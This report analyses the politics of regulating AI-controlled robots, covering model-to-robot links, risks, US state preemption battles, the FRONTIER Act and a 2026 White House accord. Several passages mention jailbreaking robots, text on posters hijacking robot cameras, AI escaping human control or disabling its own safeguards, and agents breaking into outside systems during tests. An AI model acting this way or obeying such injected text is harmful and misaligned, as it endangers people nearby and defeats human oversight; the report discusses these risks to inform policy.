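# The politics of limiting AI in robots: regulation under governments that oppose it, and the prospects for international agreement

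## Physical AI, the limits in question and how political feasibility is judged

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Robots are decades older than today's AI, and many industrial arms still repeat motions that an engineer programmed. In recent years, developers have begun to connect large AI models to machines so that the model's output directs what the machine does, a step called physical AI integration. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who announced a laboratory for physical AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, include any device with some autonomy and at least one actuator (a motor or other part that moves things) in their definition, but exclude systems that advise a person who then does the work.

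Researchers, trade unions and some governments have proposed limits on AI in robots. The United States government opposes binding rules on AI developers, both at home and in international talks, and American companies build several of the leading models. Whether a limit could pass despite this opposition depends partly on what it would cover, since models and machines connect in different ways, but more on who must approve it and what they want.

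### How models connect to machines

The most direct link is a vision-language-action model, which produces the motor commands itself. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing such models, describes their control cycle. At each step, the model receives camera images, an instruction in ordinary language such as "Pick up the coke can", and data on the robot's state, such as the position of its joints. It encodes these inputs into one internal representation and predicts an "action chunk", a short sequence of control commands. The robot executes the chunk, and the cycle repeats with new camera images.

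Developers usually build these systems on a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *HWAM* (2026) lists two current examples, π0.7 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots from the chip maker NVIDIA. The vision-language part of GR00T N1.7 is NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which *HWAM* identifies with Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *Show-Harness* (2026), fitting a model to one robot's motor signals erodes much of its broad knowledge, and a new type of task or robot usually requires new recordings.

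A model can instead plan the task and call the robot's own software to carry it out, without controlling the motors itself. Google released one such model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe how it follows a video feed, tracks the progress of a task, and hands the movement over to a vision-language-action model or to the robot's programming interface. In their demonstration, it fetches a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* explains that engineers gave the model a short list of tools, each a small script that turns a request into a call to Spot's software. The tools let the model go to a place, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it and put it down. Through that interface, the model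 can do only what is on the list. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is tuned for robotics, but a general-purpose model (a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks) can fill the same role.

In the third kind of link, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools) directs distant equipment over a network, which requires no robot in the everyday sense. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to a laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots run experiments that customers order remotely. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell parts, without living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran it, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next batch. Before each batch ran, a separate program rejected any designs that the equipment could not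 execute. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the production cost fell to 40% below the best earlier result. People still handled the reagents and improved the protocols, and the result covers a single protein.

Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared specification meant to make such connections routine. It lets any company's AI agent operate microscopes, robotic arms or anything else with a programmable interface. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* gives results from early trials. A Carnegie Mellon University team connected its instruments in eight hours, a job that used to take weeks, and the software blocked six deliberately induced faults before any hardware moved. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Anthropic's model Claude kept retrying one software command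 to clear bubbles from a fluid line until a person explained that the problem was physical.

The first two kinds of link have begun to merge. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can write movement commands for a robot without fine-tuning for the task. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra had an average success rate of 22.48% across 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. The best purpose-trained robot model it lists managed 19.34%, so both rates were low. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 81.9% on the same benchmark, but under much easier conditions, in which the model could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the official number of steps. On eight physical robot set-ups, the extra steps were mostly unavailable because real machines have safety and mechanical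 limits and their surroundings keep changing while the model computes. Speed is another obstacle. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra needed 250 calls of about 40 seconds each to control a simulated robot's locomotion for 30 seconds. The experimenters had to pause the simulated physics during the resulting computing time, which totalled roughly two and three-quarter hours.

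No one is about to run a warehouse on Astra alone, but the result makes it harder to decide which models a law should cover. A law covering only purpose-built robot models would miss a general-purpose model that can move an arm. Extending it to every model able to command a machine would take in much of the AI industry. The remaining option is to regulate the machine, or the model's connection to it, instead of the model itself.

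### Reasons for limits, and the benefits at stake

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, sort the risks of physical AI, which they call "embodied AI", into physical, informational, economic and social ones. Injury is the most obvious. Research that they cite shows that commercial four-legged robots and driving assistants can be "jailbroken" like chatbots, using prompts crafted to get round the model's safeguards. On a robot, the outcome could be a deliberate collision. The prompt can even be text in the robot's surroundings. Alt and colleagues point to trials in which text on posters and bags hijacked robots that saw it through their cameras, in varied light and from varied angles. Accidents can also happen without an attacker, and several reports cited by Perlo and colleagues found more industrial injuries after firms brought in AI-controlled robots. Some harm would be indirect,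 as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler. Alt and colleagues argue that current safety standards, which deal with the force of a collision, do not cover such cases.

Surveillance is the main informational worry. Unlike a fixed security camera, a household robot carries cameras and microphones from room to room, and Perlo and colleagues warn that a company or government with access to the data could track a person's movements around the clock. On jobs, they cite research in which deploying robots reduced human employment, and they expect more capable machines to extend the effect beyond the assembly line. They mostly set weapons aside, but note that armed forces already use AI-controlled drones with lethal intent, and that cheaper autonomous weapons (which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) could give small groups serious destructive power.

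The most far-reaching worry is that an AI system could gain the means to act without people. Today a model pursuing a harmful aim would still need people for most physical work. Alt and colleagues argue that robots could remove that dependence, first by altering their own hardware safeguards and, in the extreme case, by building and maintaining other robots. They also argue that a coup, which has always needed thousands of obedient soldiers, would need only a few people at the top if the army were automated. Both arguments concern machines that do not exist yet, and Alt and colleagues call them intuitions. They are also founding a laboratory to study the subject, which gives them a stake in its importance. Perlo and colleagues observe that batteries, on-board computing and range of motion currently limit robots in ways that do not affect software, which gives designers some time.

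The claimed benefits are just as large. Perlo and colleagues mention help for people with impaired mobility and labour for farms and factories as working-age populations shrink. Alt and colleagues, though alarmed, think physical AI could cut the cost of houses, medicines and food as sharply as generative AI cut the cost of software, and take over dangerous work. OpenAI's protein experiment is a small, measured example of this, but most of the other benefits are forecasts. Existing rules also have drawbacks. Alt and colleagues say that most work that requires a robot to touch things now requires fences or similar equipment, which prevents the close collaboration that more capable machines would allow.

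Perlo and colleagues concede that these risks overlap a good deal with the risks of language models, but they argue that making the models safe would not be enough to make the robots safe, because some failures arise only in the application. A malfunction in surgery, for example, can kill a patient even if the underlying model behaves well in conversation. They also take seriously the possibility that the market will reward safe manufacturers, as Apple has made privacy a selling point, but they expect the rush to sell products to be a stronger pressure against safety.

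The review of existing policy covers civilian uses in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It assesses how far the rules for three neighbouring technologies (conventional robots, driverless vehicles and purely digital AI agents) would carry over to physical AI. Existing rules at least partly cover physical harm and privacy. The review found a significant lack of frameworks in all three fields for job displacement, inequality, concentrated power, emotional attachment to robots and large-scale social change.

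Regulation has gaps even for the better-covered risks. Regulators can certify a driverless car partly because cars stay on roads, whereas a humanoid robot may enter homes, shops and schools, and no one has settled which agency would test it or how. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while the vehicle drives itself. Perlo and colleagues regard this as a useful precedent, but the Act builds on existing motoring law, and there is no comparable body of law for care robots.

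### What a limit could mean

People who call for limits on physical AI can have very different rules in mind.

The narrowest limit is a ban on certain uses. Perlo and colleagues suggest that governments consider whether some domains should be off-limits to physical AI altogether, and they ask whether robots should be allowed to build other robots. Such a ban is easier to pass because it doesn't affect most of the industry.

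Their main proposal is to require a licence before deployment. A national body would certify each system after safety tests, using a "model card" that records how the developer trained it, how it scored and where it is meant to operate. The law could then confine the robot to those settings. More dangerous systems would face stricter requirements, so a toy would face lighter tests than an autonomous limousine. In the strictest version, only systems with a quantitative proof of safety could be deployed.

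How much a requirement for human approval means depends on the kind of link between the AI and the robot. Nobody can usefully approve each action chunk in a continuous stream of motor commands. A person could approve each call to Spot's grasping tool, though this would slow the robot, and could easily have approved each of the six rounds in the Ginkgo laboratory. Perlo and colleagues propose a cruder version for fully autonomous machines, which would forbid deployment wherever a person could not practically step in.

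A cap on numbers would limit how many robots of some type a company or country may operate. Unlike a licence, it would address the combined effect of many robots. A fleet of individually safe robots can still put a workforce out of a job or replace an army's soldiers, and no safety test on a single machine will detect that. The cap would need a reliable count of machines, which is already difficult to obtain for the humanoid robots that factories ship today.

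A restriction by country of origin excludes foreign robots, components or models. Perlo and colleagues illustrate one motive with a hypothetical household robot that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gradually feeds its American owners misinformation. The rule would have to define origin, which could be hard for products such as GR00T N1.7, an American product with a Chinese Qwen model in its lineage.

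Origin rules matter here because they appeal to governments that dislike the other four. An anti-regulation government is one whose stated policy is to oppose binding rules on AI developers. The term is not a criticism. Such a government may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that rules would slow useful work and let a rival take the lead. It can still support some limits on robots without contradiction, such as restrictions on exports or foreign products, because these fall mainly on other countries' firms and often help its own.

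### Who has to agree

Political scientists have fairly general tools for judging whether a policy can pass, and three of them are useful here. George Tsebelis's book *Veto Players* (2002) is about the people or bodies that must consent before a policy can change. The more veto players a system has, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they all prefer to existing policy. To become law, an American federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, then either get the president's signature or win two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 senators can usually stop one.

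These obstacles favour the status quo. They make it harder to introduce rules on robots where none exist, but they also make it harder for Congress to override AI laws that American states have already passed. An anti-regulation government with a divided legislature may be able to block new federal limits but still fail to remove existing ones.

Counting veto players does not explain their preferences. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) offers one explanation. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies a great deal each and bring a slight benefit to every member of the public. Each company has good reason to pay for lobbyists, while each citizen gains too little to campaign for the rule and would enjoy the benefit anyway if others did the work. The companies can therefore defeat the rule even when its total benefit to the public exceeds its total cost to them.

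Workers in a single trade can also be a concentrated interest. The International Longshoremen's Association, the American dockworkers' union, successfully challenged port automation. Perlo and colleagues count this among "isolated victories", and it does not protect workers in other trades, such as warehouse staff. If Olson is right, limits should appear where an organised group stands to lose something specific, and rarely where the harm is spread thinly over everyone. The gaps that Perlo and colleagues found only partly fit this. Power concentration and social change are barely covered, as the theory predicts, but so is job displacement, even though unions exist to press the case. Diffuse interests do sometimes win, often after a widely reported disaster. Perlo and colleagues expect such an event to make robots a higher political priority.

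In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and each must also get the result past domestic approvers such as a legislature, a ruling party or powerful interest groups. The range of agreements that a country's approvers would accept is its win-set, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a leader in bargaining, because the leader can truthfully say that parliament will accept nothing more, but one that is too small makes a deal impossible.

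A hypothetical example shows how much the approval rule can matter. Two countries, A and B, negotiate a treaty on AI-controlled robots, whose strictness could range from 0 (no obligations) to 10 (a complete ban). B's parliament considers a weak treaty worthless and will accept anything from 4 to 8. A's parliament has nine members, and each will vote for any treaty up to a personal ceiling. Their ceilings are 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

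If A needs a simple majority, five votes suffice. Five members have ceilings of 5 or more, so A's win-set runs from 0 to 5 and overlaps with B's between 4 and 5, which makes a deal possible. If A requires two-thirds, it needs six votes, and the sixth-highest ceiling is 3. A's win-set shrinks to 0–3 while B still insists on at least 4, so the talks fail even though no member of either parliament has changed their mind. Suppose a serious robot accident then leads one of the members with a ceiling of 3 to accept 5. Six members will now vote for a treaty of strictness 5, and the overlap between 4 and 5 returns.

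The example leaves out the preferences of A's leader. Putnam pointed out that a chief negotiator can refuse to conclude an agreement that the legislature would have approved. If A's leader belongs to an anti-regulation government and will sign nothing above 1, the votes in parliament don't matter while that leader is in office. Real win-sets are also much harder to determine, because legislators bluff and bargain over several subjects at once, and people would dispute where a treaty falls on a single scale of strictness. Win-sets also depend on whether each side could check the other's compliance, because a parliament that expects the other side to cheat will accept less.

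### American routes to an international commitment

In the United States, the approval rule for an international commitment depends on its form. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, that means 67 votes, far more than either party holds, and 34 senators can block it. A treaty that required the country to license robots would usually also need an ordinary statute to create the licensing system, which the House would have to pass too.

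An executive agreement avoids the two-thirds vote. The president can make one on his own constitutional authority, under an earlier statute, or with simple majorities in both houses. It binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, but it is often easier to undo. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and after a change of president it left in 2020.

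The lightest form of international agreement is a political declaration, which creates no legal obligation and needs no vote in Congress. Governments can therefore conclude one quickly, but they can also abandon it easily. For example, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran rested on political commitments, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

All of these routes depend on the president. Congress can pass a domestic law over his veto, but it cannot negotiate or ratify an international agreement in his place. A president who opposes binding rules can therefore keep the country out of any legally binding agreement on physical AI, even if the Senate supports it, and other governments may get no more than a declaration from him. US states such as California can regulate robots within their borders for as long as federal law allows, but the Constitution forbids them to make treaties.

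## The attempt to override American state AI laws

States can regulate AI only as long as federal law does not override their laws, which is called preemption. The Constitution gives valid federal law priority, so Congress could end most state regulation of AI with a single statute. Since 2025 the Trump administration, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the technology industry have pushed for one. Few of the state laws at stake mention robots, but a state barred from regulating AI models would find it hard to limit the robots those models control.

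By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a statute, but the administration had sought a similar result through lawsuits, funding conditions and at least one letter to a state legislature.

### Two defeats in Congress

The first attempt was a clause in the bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. For ten years, it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The clause covered both existing and future laws and put no federal rules in their place. It would almost certainly have applied to a state limit on AI-controlled robots.

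Budget rules allowed the Senate to pass the bill, including the clause, by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove the clause. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, its opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. Ted Cruz, the clause's leading advocate in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so fewer senators opposed the idea than the vote suggests.

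Under Olson's theory, the technology companies should have done better, since they had the most money at stake and the public's interest was diffuse. But state legislators and attorneys general also had a specific interest in keeping their own authority. They are well organised, and many of them belong to the president's party.

Trump tried again on 18 November 2025, when he urged Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill or pass it separately, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said his party was considering it. Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass, so members often attach measures to it that might fail alone. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

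### What a president or an agency can do alone

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which needed no vote in Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

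An executive order gives instructions to federal officials. It cannot repeal a state law, and a company that breaks the state law cannot use the order as a defence. The task force therefore has to sue and persuade a judge that a particular state law violates the Constitution, for example by unduly burdening trade between states, or that it conflicts with existing federal law. The state law continues to apply unless a judge blocks it.

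Under the funding threat, a state can keep its law but loses the money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the whole broadband programme at $42.5 billion, but the order applied only to its "non-deployment" funds, the money left over from building networks. Congress created the programme and wrote its conditions, so a state could argue that the president has no power to add more. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order.

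In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework does not change anyone's legal duties, but it gives legislators a rough idea of what the president would sign.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, the FTC would treat state measures such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they clash with federal regulation. Courts sometimes find implied preemption, usually because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. But the state law must conflict with a binding federal rule. Congress can make such a rule by statute, and an agency can sometimes make one by formal regulation, if Congress has given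 it the power. A policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law it enforces. For the FTC, that law is chiefly a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which a judge may interpret differently.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has contested each of these moves. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote after the December order that the president cannot eliminate state laws, and EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency cannot preempt them either. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group outside the privacy movement, also says the authority to preempt belongs to Congress.

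Weak legal instruments can still have practical effects. A lawsuit costs a state money even if the state wins, and a legislator who expects one may soften a bill before it passes.

### The case for a single standard

The industry objects to differing state rules because a developer usually offers the same model nationwide and has little reason to train a separate one for each state. The developer can follow the strictest rules everywhere or withdraw from the state that imposes them. If it follows them everywhere, that state's legislature in effect makes policy for the other 49, whose voters had no say.

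The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At a Washington conference on 1 December 2026, its president, Matt Schruers, gave online safety laws as an example of conflicting duties, since some require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information that would let them do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He added that states might define AI products differently, and that smaller companies would find compliance the hardest and might stop serving some states.

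Some risks also cross state borders no matter what the states do. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made this point in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, while crediting several states with serious work. A cyberattack carried out with a model built in California could shut down hospitals in Ohio, and Ohio's legislature has little power over a California developer.

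Competition with China is another argument for overriding state laws. In his November 2025 post, Trump warned that China would easily catch up if American companies had to satisfy fifty sets of rules. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a milder case in May 2026, saying that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. If AI leadership has large military and economic value, the harm from even a modest delay could outweigh the benefit of a state law. But that depends on the state laws causing a real delay, and most of the 131 enacted measures may not affect how anyone trains a model.

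CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, would be extra tax revenue. Wagener's reasoning is that firms would adopt AI faster without state rules, which would raise productivity, incomes and therefore tax revenue. CCIA chose the assumptions about adoption and productivity itself, and Broadband Breakfast notes that no independent estimate supports them. If the true effect on tax revenue were half as large, the total saving would fall to roughly $320 billion, and if state laws barely slow adoption, little of it would remain. The estimate also predates the narrower bill now before Congress by eight months, so it is not a forecast of what that bill would save.

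### The replies

Opponents of preemption mostly accept that a national rule would be useful, but they object to removing state protections before Congress has agreed on a replacement, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked Congress for a federal minimum instead. Butler argued at the December conference that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, leaving the courts to resolve any remaining direct conflicts. Schruers told the same audience that the industry wanted a harmonised approach, not preemption for its own sake. The two men were therefore closer than their organisations' letters suggest, and they differed mainly over how strict the common standard should be.

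Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who used to work in sales at Google, defended state regulation at the conference. He said that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, and that different states could test different approaches. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. In June 2026 he was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. They expected technology companies to cite even a limited freeze in court to challenge state measures that Congress had meant to spare.

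Voters seem broadly to side with the states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey does not show which level of government they think should regulate it.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is weaker for robots than for chatbots. A robot works in one place at a time, so a state can set conditions for the robots inside its borders without changing a model that serves the rest of the country. Many states already do this for driverless vehicles. Differences between state laws would still raise costs for a manufacturer that sells the same robot nationwide, especially if they affected the robot's design. The argument about risks that cross borders is also weaker for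 a warehouse accident than for a cyberattack.

### Utah, Colorado and Connecticut

Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, met federal opposition early in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill applied to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. Its heaviest duties were for developers earning at least $500 million a year, which would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan. Employees who exposed problems would have gained a right to sue.

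On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the next session. Despite the clash with the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote.

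Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take steps to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced the Act with a version based on notifying the people affected, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

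Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had already delayed its start, so the lawsuits alone don't explain the changes. Federal pressure probably strengthened a campaign that Colorado businesses were already running. Still, the timing shows that a law can lose much of its content without a court finding anything wrong with it.

Connecticut's legislature, by contrast, passed SB 5 with support from both parties on 1 May 2026. The bill covers AI in employment, consumer systems and online platforms for young people. CCIA had opposed it at a hearing in March and asked for a veto on 7 May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed it.

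The White House has more influence over a Republican legislature such as Utah's than over a Democratic governor, who may gain from defying it. But Colorado's government is also Democratic, so party is at best part of the explanation. Three states are too few to separate the effect of party from that of the bills' content or the governors' views.

### The FRONTIER Act

Preemption returned to Congress in 2026 as part of a bipartisan compromise. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws. Trahan agreed, and wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped persuade her. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety duties for the largest developers with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically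 regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models.

Hendrix reports that two large software trade groups backed the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected to its preemption of state laws. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The lawmakers behind the draft then split it into 11 bills. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with a narrower preemption clause.

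The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers of such models would have to publish a report on each new one and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a risk-management plan and undergo an annual audit. Once revenue reached $5 billion and spending $10 billion, a developer would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety work and report at least every six months.

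The bill would create a federal power that could be applied to robots, although it contains no rules on them. The commerce secretary could order the suspension or restriction of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and could limit the order to particular uses or means of access. In principle, the secretary could forbid a developer to let its model control robots without restricting its use as a chatbot. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of imminent risk.

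In return, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law they have in mind, so the word "new" probably offers little protection to laws already on the books. Fiefia complained at the December conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but the July text drops the draft's three-year limit, so the bar would last until Congress repealed it.

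### A robot licence under the bill

Suppose a state requires a licence to let a general-purpose model control a robot, and a warehouse company there wants to connect a large developer's model to its robotic arms. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licence requirement could be valid or void depending on how the state legislature wrote it.

The bill blocks a state law only if the law puts an obligation on a developer in one of the three areas. The area closest to a licence is auditing and verification, which expressly includes any certification or "other approval" that a developer must obtain before releasing a model, as long as the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, and happen in one of a few listed ways. These include a model evading human control,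 and conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or assault if a person did it. A licence intended to stop a fleet of robots from escaping control would relate to catastrophic risk, but one intended to prevent crushed hands or lost jobs would not.

Whether the bill would void a state licensing law also depends on who needs the licence. If the warehouse needs it, the law is preserved, because the warehouse is a user of AI and the bill expressly protects state rules on "the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users". But the bill would void a law that requires the developer to get approval before releasing any model that can move a robot, if the state justifies that requirement by catastrophic risk.

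A licence is a difficult case if the warehouse must hold it but cannot get it without the developer's help. The state might reasonably want evidence of how the model behaves under attack, and only the developer may be able to provide it. The bill preserves rules for users on condition that they impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding "model development, training, evaluation, or release". The state would argue that it had imposed nothing on the developer, which could refuse to run the tests and lose the customer. The developer would call this an evaluation requirement in effect, since without the tests no one in the state could use its model in a robot. The word "imposed" supports the state's reading, but the developer could appeal to the purpose of the condition, which is to stop states from regulating the building of models through developers' customers.

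Many robotics companies are also hard to classify as developers or deployers. Under the bill, a developer is any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use, unless it is "solely a deployer". A robot maker that further trains a general-purpose model on recordings of its own machines is arguably a developer, while a company that installs someone else's model unchanged probably is not. The bill never defines "deployer", though its definition of "deploy" (making a frontier model available to a third party) fits a company that sells robots better than a warehouse that uses them.

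This part of the bill also refers to "an AI model", not only to frontier models. On a literal reading, the maker of a small robot model would have no federal duties and would still be immune from state duties in the three areas. The headings and the sponsors' summary refer to frontier AI, so a court might well reject that reading.

The safest state law, which would probably survive preemption, would license the robot's operator on grounds of ordinary physical safety and test the whole robot in its workplace, without demanding anything from the model's developer. A state could go further and license every machine above a certain strength that moves among people, whatever software runs it, because the bill also preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Both laws could keep a dangerous robot out of a warehouse, but a state could not use them to make a developer reveal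 why its model was dangerous if the reason was a catastrophic risk.

### The turn to a federal floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed changing the bill to use floor preemption, in which the federal rules are a minimum that replaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing. The hypothetical licence would then be much safer from preemption, even in the version that binds developers, because the bill has no robot licence and a state that adds one is presumably stricter. Someone would still have to decide which laws count as more protective. That is easy when one law allows 15 days to report an incident and another allows 72 hours, but much harder when a state replaces audits with a licensing system. By the end of November, Trahan had released only an outline of the change, not the full text.

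With a federal floor, the industry would lose most of what it wanted from preemption, because companies would have new federal duties and would still have to follow stricter laws in California or New York. A floor also conflicts with the uniform national standard promised in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which was supposed to prevent a patchwork of state laws. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

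Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but a bill with a floor would still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. It would also need the signature of a president who has spent more than a year trying to weaken state AI laws. At the December conference, Butler did not expect any AI bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive one. Schruers expected some federal progress but doubted it would be comprehensive.

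## The White House accord and the 2026 midterm elections

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that AI agents had entered the computer systems of outside organisations during tests. Executives at several leading companies then called for slower development of the most advanced models, warning that people could otherwise lose control of them.

These calls put the Trump administration in an awkward position, because it had presented its opposition to binding rules as a defence of American AI companies. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so each executive had reason to want a commitment that covered the other companies too. The president could offer such a commitment without asking Congress for a law.

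### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord to the summer's disclosures.

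The name can mislead because most writers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, while the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order issued the same day directed federal bodies to adopt the new term wherever the law allows and to propose a definition within 60 days.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

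1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
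3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Some of its content was already normal practice, since AI companies were testing their own models and publishing safety assessments before September. The outside auditor and the board committee go further, at least for a company that had neither.

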